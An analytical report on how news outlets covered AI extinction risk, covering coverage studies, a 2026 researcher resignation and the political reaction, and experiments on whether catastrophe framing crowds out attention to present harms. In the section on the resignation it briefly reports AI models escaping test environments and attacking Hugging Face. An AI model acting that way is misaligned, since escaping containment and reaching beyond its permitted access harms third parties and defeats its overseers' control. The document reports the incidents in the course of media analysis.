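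Nieman Lab reports that research on British headlines from the first months of 2023 found a similar mixture of hopes that AI would solve society's problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers".

Comparisons with nuclear weapons were common by then. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. They found that comparing AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change was a common theme in all three. They give no count, so "common" could mean a few dozen articles or several hundred. Their period includes the summer of 2023, just after the extinction statement listed AI alongside nuclear war, which may be why they noticed a theme that hardly appears in the American articles from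 2021 and 2022.

Magalhães and Smit found that reporters treated AI's arrival as unavoidable but its outcome as uncertain, and they reject the idea that journalists simply hyped it. Magalhães thinks this coverage served big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist AI altogether. An article that compares AI to the atomic bomb may therefore give readers a strong sense of danger without suggesting that anyone could stop AI.

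### How extinction ranked among AI's harms

The most useful figure for this question comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers searched a database of online news for English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only articles from national news outlets and dropped those they could not open, often because of paywalls, which left 42,853. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that reported harm from AI and to summarise each harm. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries, which they sorted by type of harm.

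| Type of harm | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abuse images, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

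An article could report several harms, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Existential risk ranked fifth of the six, with about 1,180 articles. Economic harms appeared in 25.3% of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risk.

The 7.2% is a share of only the articles that reported harm. Existential risk accounts for about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles about AI.

Catastrophic AI risk is broader than the existential category. Allaham and colleagues put chatbots that explain how to build chemical or biological weapons under content safety, along with sexual images and hate speech. An article about terrorists using AI to start a pandemic could therefore fall under content safety, so coverage of catastrophic risk as a whole is probably higher than 7.2%.

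When the researchers compared the software's classifications with their own on 1,060 summaries, they found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They had twelve categories of harm but published results only for the six that the software recognised reliably, so existential risk might rank lower than fifth on the full list. These errors could change the figure by a few points, but if the press had written mainly about extinction, the results would almost certainly still have shown it.

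Mentions of existential risk varied somewhat by region and by outlets' politics. They were most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and least common in Africa. Outlets that an independent rating site classed as right-biased mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harm, compared with 6.8% for left-biased outlets.

The same three researchers looked further into politics in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They sorted 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven types of risk. They compared political leanings only among the American outlets, which supplied 7,893 of the articles.

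One of the seven types was "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and 20% of the American articles mentioned it. Left-biased outlets tended to write about unreliable products, such as a chatbot with "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Right-biased outlets wrote more about AI that might cause mass deaths or escape human control. But the researchers give examples of this difference rather than a count, and right-biased outlets published less than 6% of the American articles, or around 450. Right-biased outlets were also more interested in misuse, including the complaint that companies or the government were making AI "woke".

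People could quote the 20% as evidence that the press was preoccupied with dangerous AI, or the 7.2% as evidence that it neglected the subject. Both studies use the same database and cover the same months, so most of the gap comes from how the researchers defined their categories. The 20% includes coverage of chatbots inventing court cases as well as coverage of AI killing everyone.

Readers' fears did not follow the politics of the outlets. In YouGov's polls, concern that AI would end humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed flat among conservatives, who might have been expected to become more worried if right-biased outlets wrote about extinction more. Coverage and public response also differed on environmental harm. It received the least coverage in the 27-country study, with about a quarter as many articles as existential risk, but two years later American voters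 were rejecting data centres partly because of the electricity and water they use.

### After the spring of 2023

Many people remember interest in AI catastrophe fading after the summer of 2023. The podcast episode with Nate Soares, for example, was about why people had stopped talking about it. Their impression is hard to check because no published count seems to track articles about catastrophe year by year after that summer. The 27-country study runs to October 2024 but combines all its months into one figure.

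Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Of these, 11 were mainly about long-term risks, including extinction and other hypothetical dangers, 31 were about short-term risks such as biased policing software, and 32 made no argument about risk. Both kinds of warning became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, but short-term warnings increased much more.

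Bruinsma and colleagues begin their paper by saying that much media attention had turned to long-term risk since the open letter, but in their own sample, short-term risk was nearly three times as common as long-term risk. A campaigner would have the best chance of publishing a warning in the opinion pages, so news pages may have contained even fewer warnings.

Very few people wrote the long-term warnings. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, and no computer scientist, politician or charity wrote any. The British coverage from 2014 onwards also relied on a handful of people. A subject that depends on so few people will tend to appear when one of them publishes a book or resigns and disappear when they are quiet, so coverage could drop for a while even if no editor had lost interest.

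The extinction statement may have had little lasting effect on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to win public support for AI safety, calls it the most successful attempt so far to draw attention to the most severe risks, but reports little strong evidence that public interest increased afterwards.

The Wall Street Journal's coverage of AI risk in general grew between 2016 and 2025. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) searched 387,051 of the newspaper's articles from those years for ones that contained at least one AI term and at least one word connected with risk. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, rising especially steeply after 2022.

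The method catches many articles that have nothing to do with dangerous AI. The list of risk words has 139 forms, including "fear" and "crisis", and they can appear anywhere in the text. A report on a bank's losses that mentions its new chatbot would qualify. Shen later sorted the articles into 18 topics and checked the 20 most typical articles in each. In four topics, at most three of the 20 were about harm from AI.

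The Journal did write about AI catastrophe. Shen's examples include an article headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". Safety and failures still received a weight of zero when Shen matched the topics to the same seven types of risk as in the six-country study. Shen did this by comparing each topic's most typical words with a written definition of each risk, a method that can easily miss a subject that appears in only a few articles.

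Three publications put extinction back in the news in 2025. In April a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and people may lose control of them. Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September. In October Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Press coverage of all three seems to have been smaller than the coverage of extinction risk in spring 2023, but nobody appears to have measured the difference.

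Matt Shumer's essay reached a far larger audience in February 2026, though most of the argument about it concerned jobs. Search data would help show whether people were looking for information about extinction in these months, but Ryazanov and colleagues' Google data cover only searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and stop in October 2023. Those searches rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, but people who search for "ChatGPT" usually want to use it.

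### How both sides can cite the same counts

When press coverage of AI grows quickly, the number of articles about AI catastrophe can rise steeply even if they remain a small share of that coverage.

In the study of ChatGPT's effect, the number of articles containing language of danger rose mostly because the press published more articles about AI. Before ChatGPT's release, 37.7% of 132 articles a month contained such language, or about 50. Afterwards, 44.8% of 842 a month did, or about 377. The number rose more than sevenfold, while the share rose by less than a fifth.

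The Wall Street Journal's figures allow a rough guess about catastrophe. Suppose that existential risk had always made up 7.24% of the Journal's articles on AI risk, as it did of articles about harm in the 27-country study, and that the Journal published the same number of articles every year, about 38,700. Then:

2016: 38,700 × 0.31% × 7.24% ≈ 9 articles a year

2025: 38,700 × 7.70% × 7.24% ≈ 216 articles a year

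A reader would have gone from one article every six weeks to about four a week, even though catastrophe's share of AI risk coverage never grew. The real numbers are probably lower, because many of the articles in Shen's count are only loosely about AI risk. But the example shows how a regular reader can feel surrounded by predictions of doom while a campaigner correctly complains that more than nine in ten articles about AI's harms don't mention extinction.

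These figures count against the stronger claims on both sides. The press no longer ignored the danger after the spring of 2023. But at least until October 2024, reporters wrote about jobs, elections, privacy and bias far more often than extinction, so extinction had not replaced those harms in the coverage. Shares of coverage can't show whether reporters would have written about those harms even more without the extinction warnings.

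Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in coverage of AI. It also criticizes sensational articles about killer robots. Both can be accurate, since a few alarming articles could stand out among many positive ones about business.

The risk of extinction can shape how people argue about AI even if few articles are about it. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) describes an article in which Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues name existential risk as one of four main stories people tell about the technology. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 people who work in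 AI. One of the three main debates they identified was about the morality of using AI, particularly whether to slow down or speed up its development. The possibility of extinction gives people a reason to take a side in that debate.

Counting articles also gives Time's "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover the same weight as a paragraph at the bottom of a business report. None of these studies can test the CNN writer's complaint about homepages, because the researchers didn't record where editors placed the articles. Someone could test it with archived homepages and front pages.

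Calling 7% too little or too much also requires a comparison. Researchers could test whether the press neglects AI in particular by counting articles about nuclear war and pandemics in the same newspapers over the same years. Those dangers may also get little coverage in years without a crisis.

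## What happened when extinction warnings led the news in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and explained why in posts on X. By the following Monday, ABC and NBC were leading their evening news with the dangers of AI, and President Trump was calling those dangers a hoax.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. People were already nervous about AI when he left. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and accessed real computer systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,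 had published an essay urging extreme caution.

### From X to the evening news

Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He believed Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

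He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press, but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately." If he is right, their fear is sincere, but this is only his account, and he named nobody.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (keeping AI systems to the aims people give them), soon replied publicly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

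*‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN story by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, mentions a follow-up in which Hubinger pointed to Anthropic's own risk report. The report acknowledges the concern but says present AI is unlikely to gain that much power. Anthropic referred CNN to the follow-up when asked for comment.

Journalists muddled the two men's statements almost at once:

- Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, used a headline closer to Hubinger's period, which runs to 2036.
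- The host of PBS News Hour seemed to attribute the 10% to Coxon.
- Gold and colleagues reported that Hubinger put the chance "under 10%", the opposite of what he wrote.

On Wednesday 9 September, PBS News Hour opened with the resignation. Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News that day, and Daily Wire listed Variety, Time and NBC News among the outlets that ran similar stories. The Wall Street Journal had interviewed him first and published its article around the time he posted on X, so the press coverage didn't come from the post alone.

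By Thursday, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano had backed the warning, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk echoed him. Stocks fell amid the alarm, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP news agency report. On Monday the UN's human rights chief urged governments and companies to act, and Trump posted about AI six times. ABC and NBC led with the subject that evening, when editors had far more to report than one researcher's post.

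### How many people saw the post

The post's view count rose quickly. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported more than 70 million views on Wednesday evening. Axios reported 142 million after about 36 hours, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported over 150 million on Thursday afternoon.

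The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight", but that figure counts views, not people.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's audience with the audiences for two earlier resignations. The table adds Matt Shumer's essay, which was mainly about work.

| Post on X | Writer's position | Views |
|---|---|---|
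| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Leaving as a head of safety research at OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Leaving Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer, February 2026 | Running an AI start-up | More than 80 million in about a week |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Leaving Anthropic's pretraining research | Over 150 million in two days |

Sharma and Shumer posted in the same week in February. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that several insiders quit or went public with grave concerns that week. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", but Shumer's post about jobs drew about seventy times as many views in two days, though he had no inside knowledge of the leading laboratories. Alarming posts about AI could therefore already attract an enormous audience in February.

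### Why this warning spread

Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon, told PBS that the warning got attention partly because Coxon was quitting the industry and no longer had "skin in the game". But Leike and Hinton had also quit, and both were far more senior than Coxon, whom Gold and colleagues called "relatively junior". A named insider may have been necessary for the warning to get attention, but that can't explain why Coxon's resignation drew about 25 times as many views as Leike's.

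Several writers at the time thought the reply from Hubinger, a colleague who agreed with Coxon, mattered more than Coxon's resignation. Gold and colleagues wrote that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger commented. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thought Coxon's claims were not unprecedented and found the replies more shocking. Ramkumar noted that Anthropic's staff could have distanced themselves from Coxon, but one of its top scientists agreed with him instead.

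This is the best-supported explanation, though it rests on reporters' impressions of the timing. The two posts appeared within about a day of each other. Hourly view counts could show whether the audience jumped after Hubinger's reply, but nobody seems to have published them.

Mink (2026), in *An Anthropic exit becomes an extinction debate*, described Hubinger's estimate as the line "echoing across the Internet". Other people had given similar odds for years without attracting as much attention. Hubinger's estimate may have attracted more because he was a serving employee responsible for the problem, and he admitted in the same post that his company had no plan to solve it.

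An open letter from July helps to separate these causes. After OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and Pachocki, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter therefore had current insiders, senior names and a recent incident behind it, but Lichtenberg counts it among the warnings that had much less effect. One obvious difference is that the signatories asked for a policy in words few people outside the industry would repeat to a friend, whereas Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans.

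Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported that it might do so as early as mid-October, at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. The planned sale gave financial reporters a reason to follow the story. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

The evidence that Anthropic planned the episode is weak. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did still own OpenAI shares. The warning also created a problem for the sale, because David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic pause it pending an investigation of Coxon's claims.

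**Advances and incidents.** Forlini and her editor at Fortune thought the attack on Hugging Face had prepared people to believe Coxon, because it was a concrete example of AI doing what would be a crime if a person did it. The timing fits, since the attack came after Sharma's resignation and before Coxon's. AI systems had also become much more capable and independent over the year. But the July letter shows that the incidents didn't guarantee attention for every later warning.

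Lichtenberg argues that Coxon had a readier audience than his predecessors because Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. People who already distrust AI companies may more readily believe that those companies are reckless. But most opponents cite electricity and water, and Lichtenberg offers no evidence that they were the people sharing Coxon's post.

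Lichtenberg also considers what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others. Small chance events early on, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide whether a cascade happens. Cascades can spread true warnings as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

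Because there has been only one such episode, nobody can measure how much each cause contributed. The colleague's reply and the summer's incidents are the best-supported explanations, and the theory that Anthropic staged the warning to sell shares is the least supported.

### How outlets covered it

No one seems to have published a systematic comparison of September's coverage, so any account of how outlets differed has to rely on individual programmes and articles.

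Bonilla called AI the "consensus top story" of the three main evening newscasts on 14 September. He accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" and praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. His employer, the Media Research Center, campaigns against what it sees as falsehoods in the mainstream press. His article is decent evidence that the newscasts led with AI, but his description of their tone is one critic's opinion.

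PBS News Hour covered the warnings carefully in about seven minutes. Its host, Geoff Bennett, pointed out that the researchers were describing a theoretical chain of events involving much more capable AI, and asked whether people in the industry had selfish reasons to raise the alarm. Ramkumar explained how AI that improves itself might learn to reject human commands, and added that the researchers weren't necessarily calling this highly probable.

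NPR also tried to explain the danger. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, published on 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) asked whether AI could wipe out humanity and, if so, how. Four days later, the public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, to the debate itself.

Fox News aired Baier's interview with Coxon on 9 September, but it also published complaints about the attention he was getting. On 13 September its site ran *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (Kurtz, 2026), which raised questions about media hype and the industry's motives. On 18 September, *BROADCAST BIAS* (Graham, 2026) compared the networks' warnings to past "global warming panic".

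Other conservative outlets were just as divided. The headline on Megyn Kelly's site, *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), described Coxon as a whistleblower, while the Daily Wire's writer thought only a few people gained from AI "hysteria". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, disputed that Coxon was blowing the whistle on either company, because Coxon had revealed no private information about them.

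Fortune published at least four articles on the resignation in two days. One, a commentary by Forlini, welcomed the warning but complained that Coxon gave no documents, proposed no law and named no project that anyone could stop. The objection is fair if the post is read as a guide to action, but weaker if it is read as a report of what his colleagues believed, because several of them confirmed it under their own names.

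In Britain, the left-wing site Novara Media reported the resignation on 9 September under Williamson's headline, and the BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Hinton. Two weeks later, Linehan (2026) wrote in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". These examples are too few to show whether British or Irish journalism differs from American journalism.

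### The hoax and the ban

American politicians responded within a day or two, and at first members of both parties expressed alarm. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell" and said AI needed guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

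Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned against getting caught up in a "doom loop" and described Coxon's message as familiar fears gathered into one well-written tweet, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Trump went much further on 14 September, writing "I am the Hoax Buster" and calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Trump then telephoned a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang of Nvidia took the call on stage. Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

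Trump and Sacks explained the warnings differently. Sacks thinks companies like Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise money and get rules that suit them. Trump asked why the companies would want rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also blamed Democrats for stoking the panic. His posts gave political reporters a reason to cover a subject mostly left to technology reporters, so his attempt to dismiss the warnings probably brought them more coverage.

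Trump repeated the dismissal a week later. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reported his assurance that robots would not attack people any time soon. On 30 September, Wilkins's *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (2026) reported that a session with journalists ended abruptly when one began to challenge Trump about the word "hoax".

Senator Bernie Sanders had taken the opposite position before Coxon resigned. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported his proposal on 3 September, so Coxon's post can't have caused it, though the post gave Sanders a much larger audience.

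On 9 September, Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that Sanders was inviting senators from both parties to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, gave the briefing's date as 16 September and listed the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Sanders presented his bill a week after that date. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a Cabinet seat, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) adds that it would pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban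 proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Campaigners had for years compared AI to nuclear weapons to describe the size of the danger.

### Whether the attention lasted

Extinction stayed in the news for at least two weeks. Waters (2026) reports in *Washington Week Host* that on 18 September, ten days after Coxon's post, the host of PBS's *Washington Week* said AI's threats to humanity had "reached a fever pitch". At the end of the month, Houck (2026) complained in *We Are DOOMED* that ABC and CBS were criticising the White House for producing no regulations at its AI summit.

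No published count of articles, airtime or internet searches seems to cover October through early December, so it is unclear how far attention to extinction risk fell or whether it settled above its August level.

AI remained a political subject. On 18 November, Fondacaro (2026) criticised Whoopi Goldberg in *Whoopi* for suggesting on ABC's *The View* that AI companies had caused technology outages because they were angry about the midterm elections and coming regulation. The argument was about AI companies' power, and extinction was not the headline. Houck, Fondacaro and Bonilla all write for the same site. Its writers pick out broadcasts they dislike, so their articles show that a subject came up but not how often.

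Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also kept campaigning, with statements on AI on 28 September, 5 November and 18 November. The last condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" to build AI that improves itself. A campaign group would probably issue such statements whether or not the press was interested.

The public's priorities barely changed, judging by Gallup's monthly poll. The share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem was the same in October as in August.

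Researchers could settle much of this with little effort by searching television transcripts and newspaper databases. For each week from August to December, they could count the items that mention both AI and extinction and divide by the total number of items about AI. They would also need to separate news about the danger from news about Trump's quarrel with the people who warned of it.

### What readers were learning

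Axios wrote that the panic erupted after "millions discovered" that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. The British commentator Doyle thought the biggest surprise was how few people had already known. In a group chat of journalists, a friend who reports on the arts asked Forlini, who covers AI, what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". No earlier warning had come up in that chat.

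A figure close to Hubinger's had already been public for four years. Nolan recalls the 2022 AI Impacts survey that Tegmark had cited, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, so the wording must have affected the answers.

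Nobody surveyed the people who saw Coxon's post, so the claim that millions were surprised is a reporter's inference. It is also hard to reconcile with the polls, since about half of Americans told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Perhaps many people already had the fear, from films or a general distrust of machines, and learned in September that people building AI shared it. A pollster could have tested this by asking people, before and after Coxon's post, what they thought AI researchers believed.

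The episode disproves the strongest claim of neglect, that the press will not cover extinction risk prominently. One resignation and one reply put the subject at the top of PBS News Hour within about a day, and ABC and NBC led with AI the next Monday. It would have been hard to repeat the complaint about homepages that CNN's newsletter writer made in 2023.

But a weaker version of the complaint still holds. Researchers had given similar odds since 2022, and reporters had published them, but few readers noticed. Editors led with the warnings when they had a resignation, a quarrel among executives and an angry president to report, none of which changed the probability of extinction. The summer's incidents were better evidence about the danger, and they had happened weeks before most people heard of Jacob Coxon.

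## Whether coverage of catastrophe draws attention from other harms

Three days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Albergotti (2026) warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks such as economic upheaval. Critics had made this argument since 2023, often reasoning that people and institutions have limited attention. The claim is causal, so researchers can test it. If it is right, more attention to AI catastrophe should leave present harms with less attention, concern or money than they would otherwise have had.

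It is hard to tell whether coverage of catastrophe reduces coverage of other harms, because that depends on how much coverage those harms would otherwise have received. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about biased software one year and 150 the next, after a wave of extinction warnings. The warnings could still have displaced articles about bias, if editors would have published 200 without them. A fall to 80 wouldn't prove that the warnings displaced any, since the number might have fallen because a big court case about bias had ended.

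*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem with one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction distracts people from present harms by increasing hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation for why warnings and investment rose together: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people worry more about extinction. The paper also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

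### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The researchers chose who saw warnings about catastrophic AI risk and compared them with similar people who did not. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody was in more than one experiment.

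Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

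Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- Capability: how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the problem was to happen within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the problem would be if it happened.

The February study asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then decided that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in May and used all three measures in June. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's ratings.

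| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
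| Likelihood, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck.

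The warnings made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range.

If the warnings had distracted people, the ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only the February increase was clearly more than chance. The exception was in May, when people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not appear again in the June study, which had more participants and had each of them rate every statement instead of one of each kind. The June figures imply a true change in impact between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

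In June, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is unsurprising, because bias and misinformation already exist, and even someone terrified of extinction should think they are more likely than extinction in the next ten years.

Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, perhaps because they were not picturing everyone's death. The scale may also have been too short, since someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can give extinction only a 10. These ratings don't show which danger people would put first if they had to choose.

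The paper's title states the finding less cautiously than Hoes did in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

### Surveys before and after a news item

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, surveyed 350 Americans in seven groups of 50. Each group answered some questions, read or watched one news item about AI, and answered the questions again.

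Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Both averages rose in every group.

| News item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on stopping AI going rogue | about 8 points | 1.5 |
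| Fox News, video of the White House's response | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory also asked people to list three events that might cause human extinction in the next century. After The Economist's item, 52% gave AI more prominence in their answers than before, compared with 48% for CNN and about 30% for the two Fox items. Each group had 50 people, so the gap between The Economist and CNN is only two people.

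These surveys had no control group that saw an unrelated item. Participants answered the same questions shortly before and after seeing a warning about AI, so many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The Observatory also measured only the immediate effect and acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the effect lasted. Someone whose estimate rises by 11 points after reading Yudkowsky's article may return to their earlier estimate within days.

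The Observatory had asked for the same list in a survey in December 2022. Before seeing any news item, 6.9% of participants mentioned AI that December and 12.3% did in April, an increase of 78%, although the Observatory's post gives it as 178%. The increase suggests that the warnings, or ChatGPT, had led a few more people to think of the danger.

None of these questions was about AI's present harms. Respondents could give only three answers, so anyone who already had three could add AI only by dropping another, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. This limit forced a kind of crowding out. The surveys support only the first half of the distraction argument, that news about extinction can make people more afraid of it.

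### Worry and attention

People can pay less attention to a threat without worrying about it less. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the arrival of Covid-19 to test whether a new threat displaces older ones. They asked people in the United States, Italy and China what they worried about and paid attention to, and tracked attention in the news and on Twitter. As attention to Covid and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

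Hoes and Gilardi's ratings measure something closer to worry than to attention, so their participants might have stayed as concerned about bias while reading fewer articles about it. But extinction and bias are both dangers of AI, unlike a virus and the climate, which are separate subjects, so a reader who becomes interested in AI through an extinction warning may go on to read about bias too.

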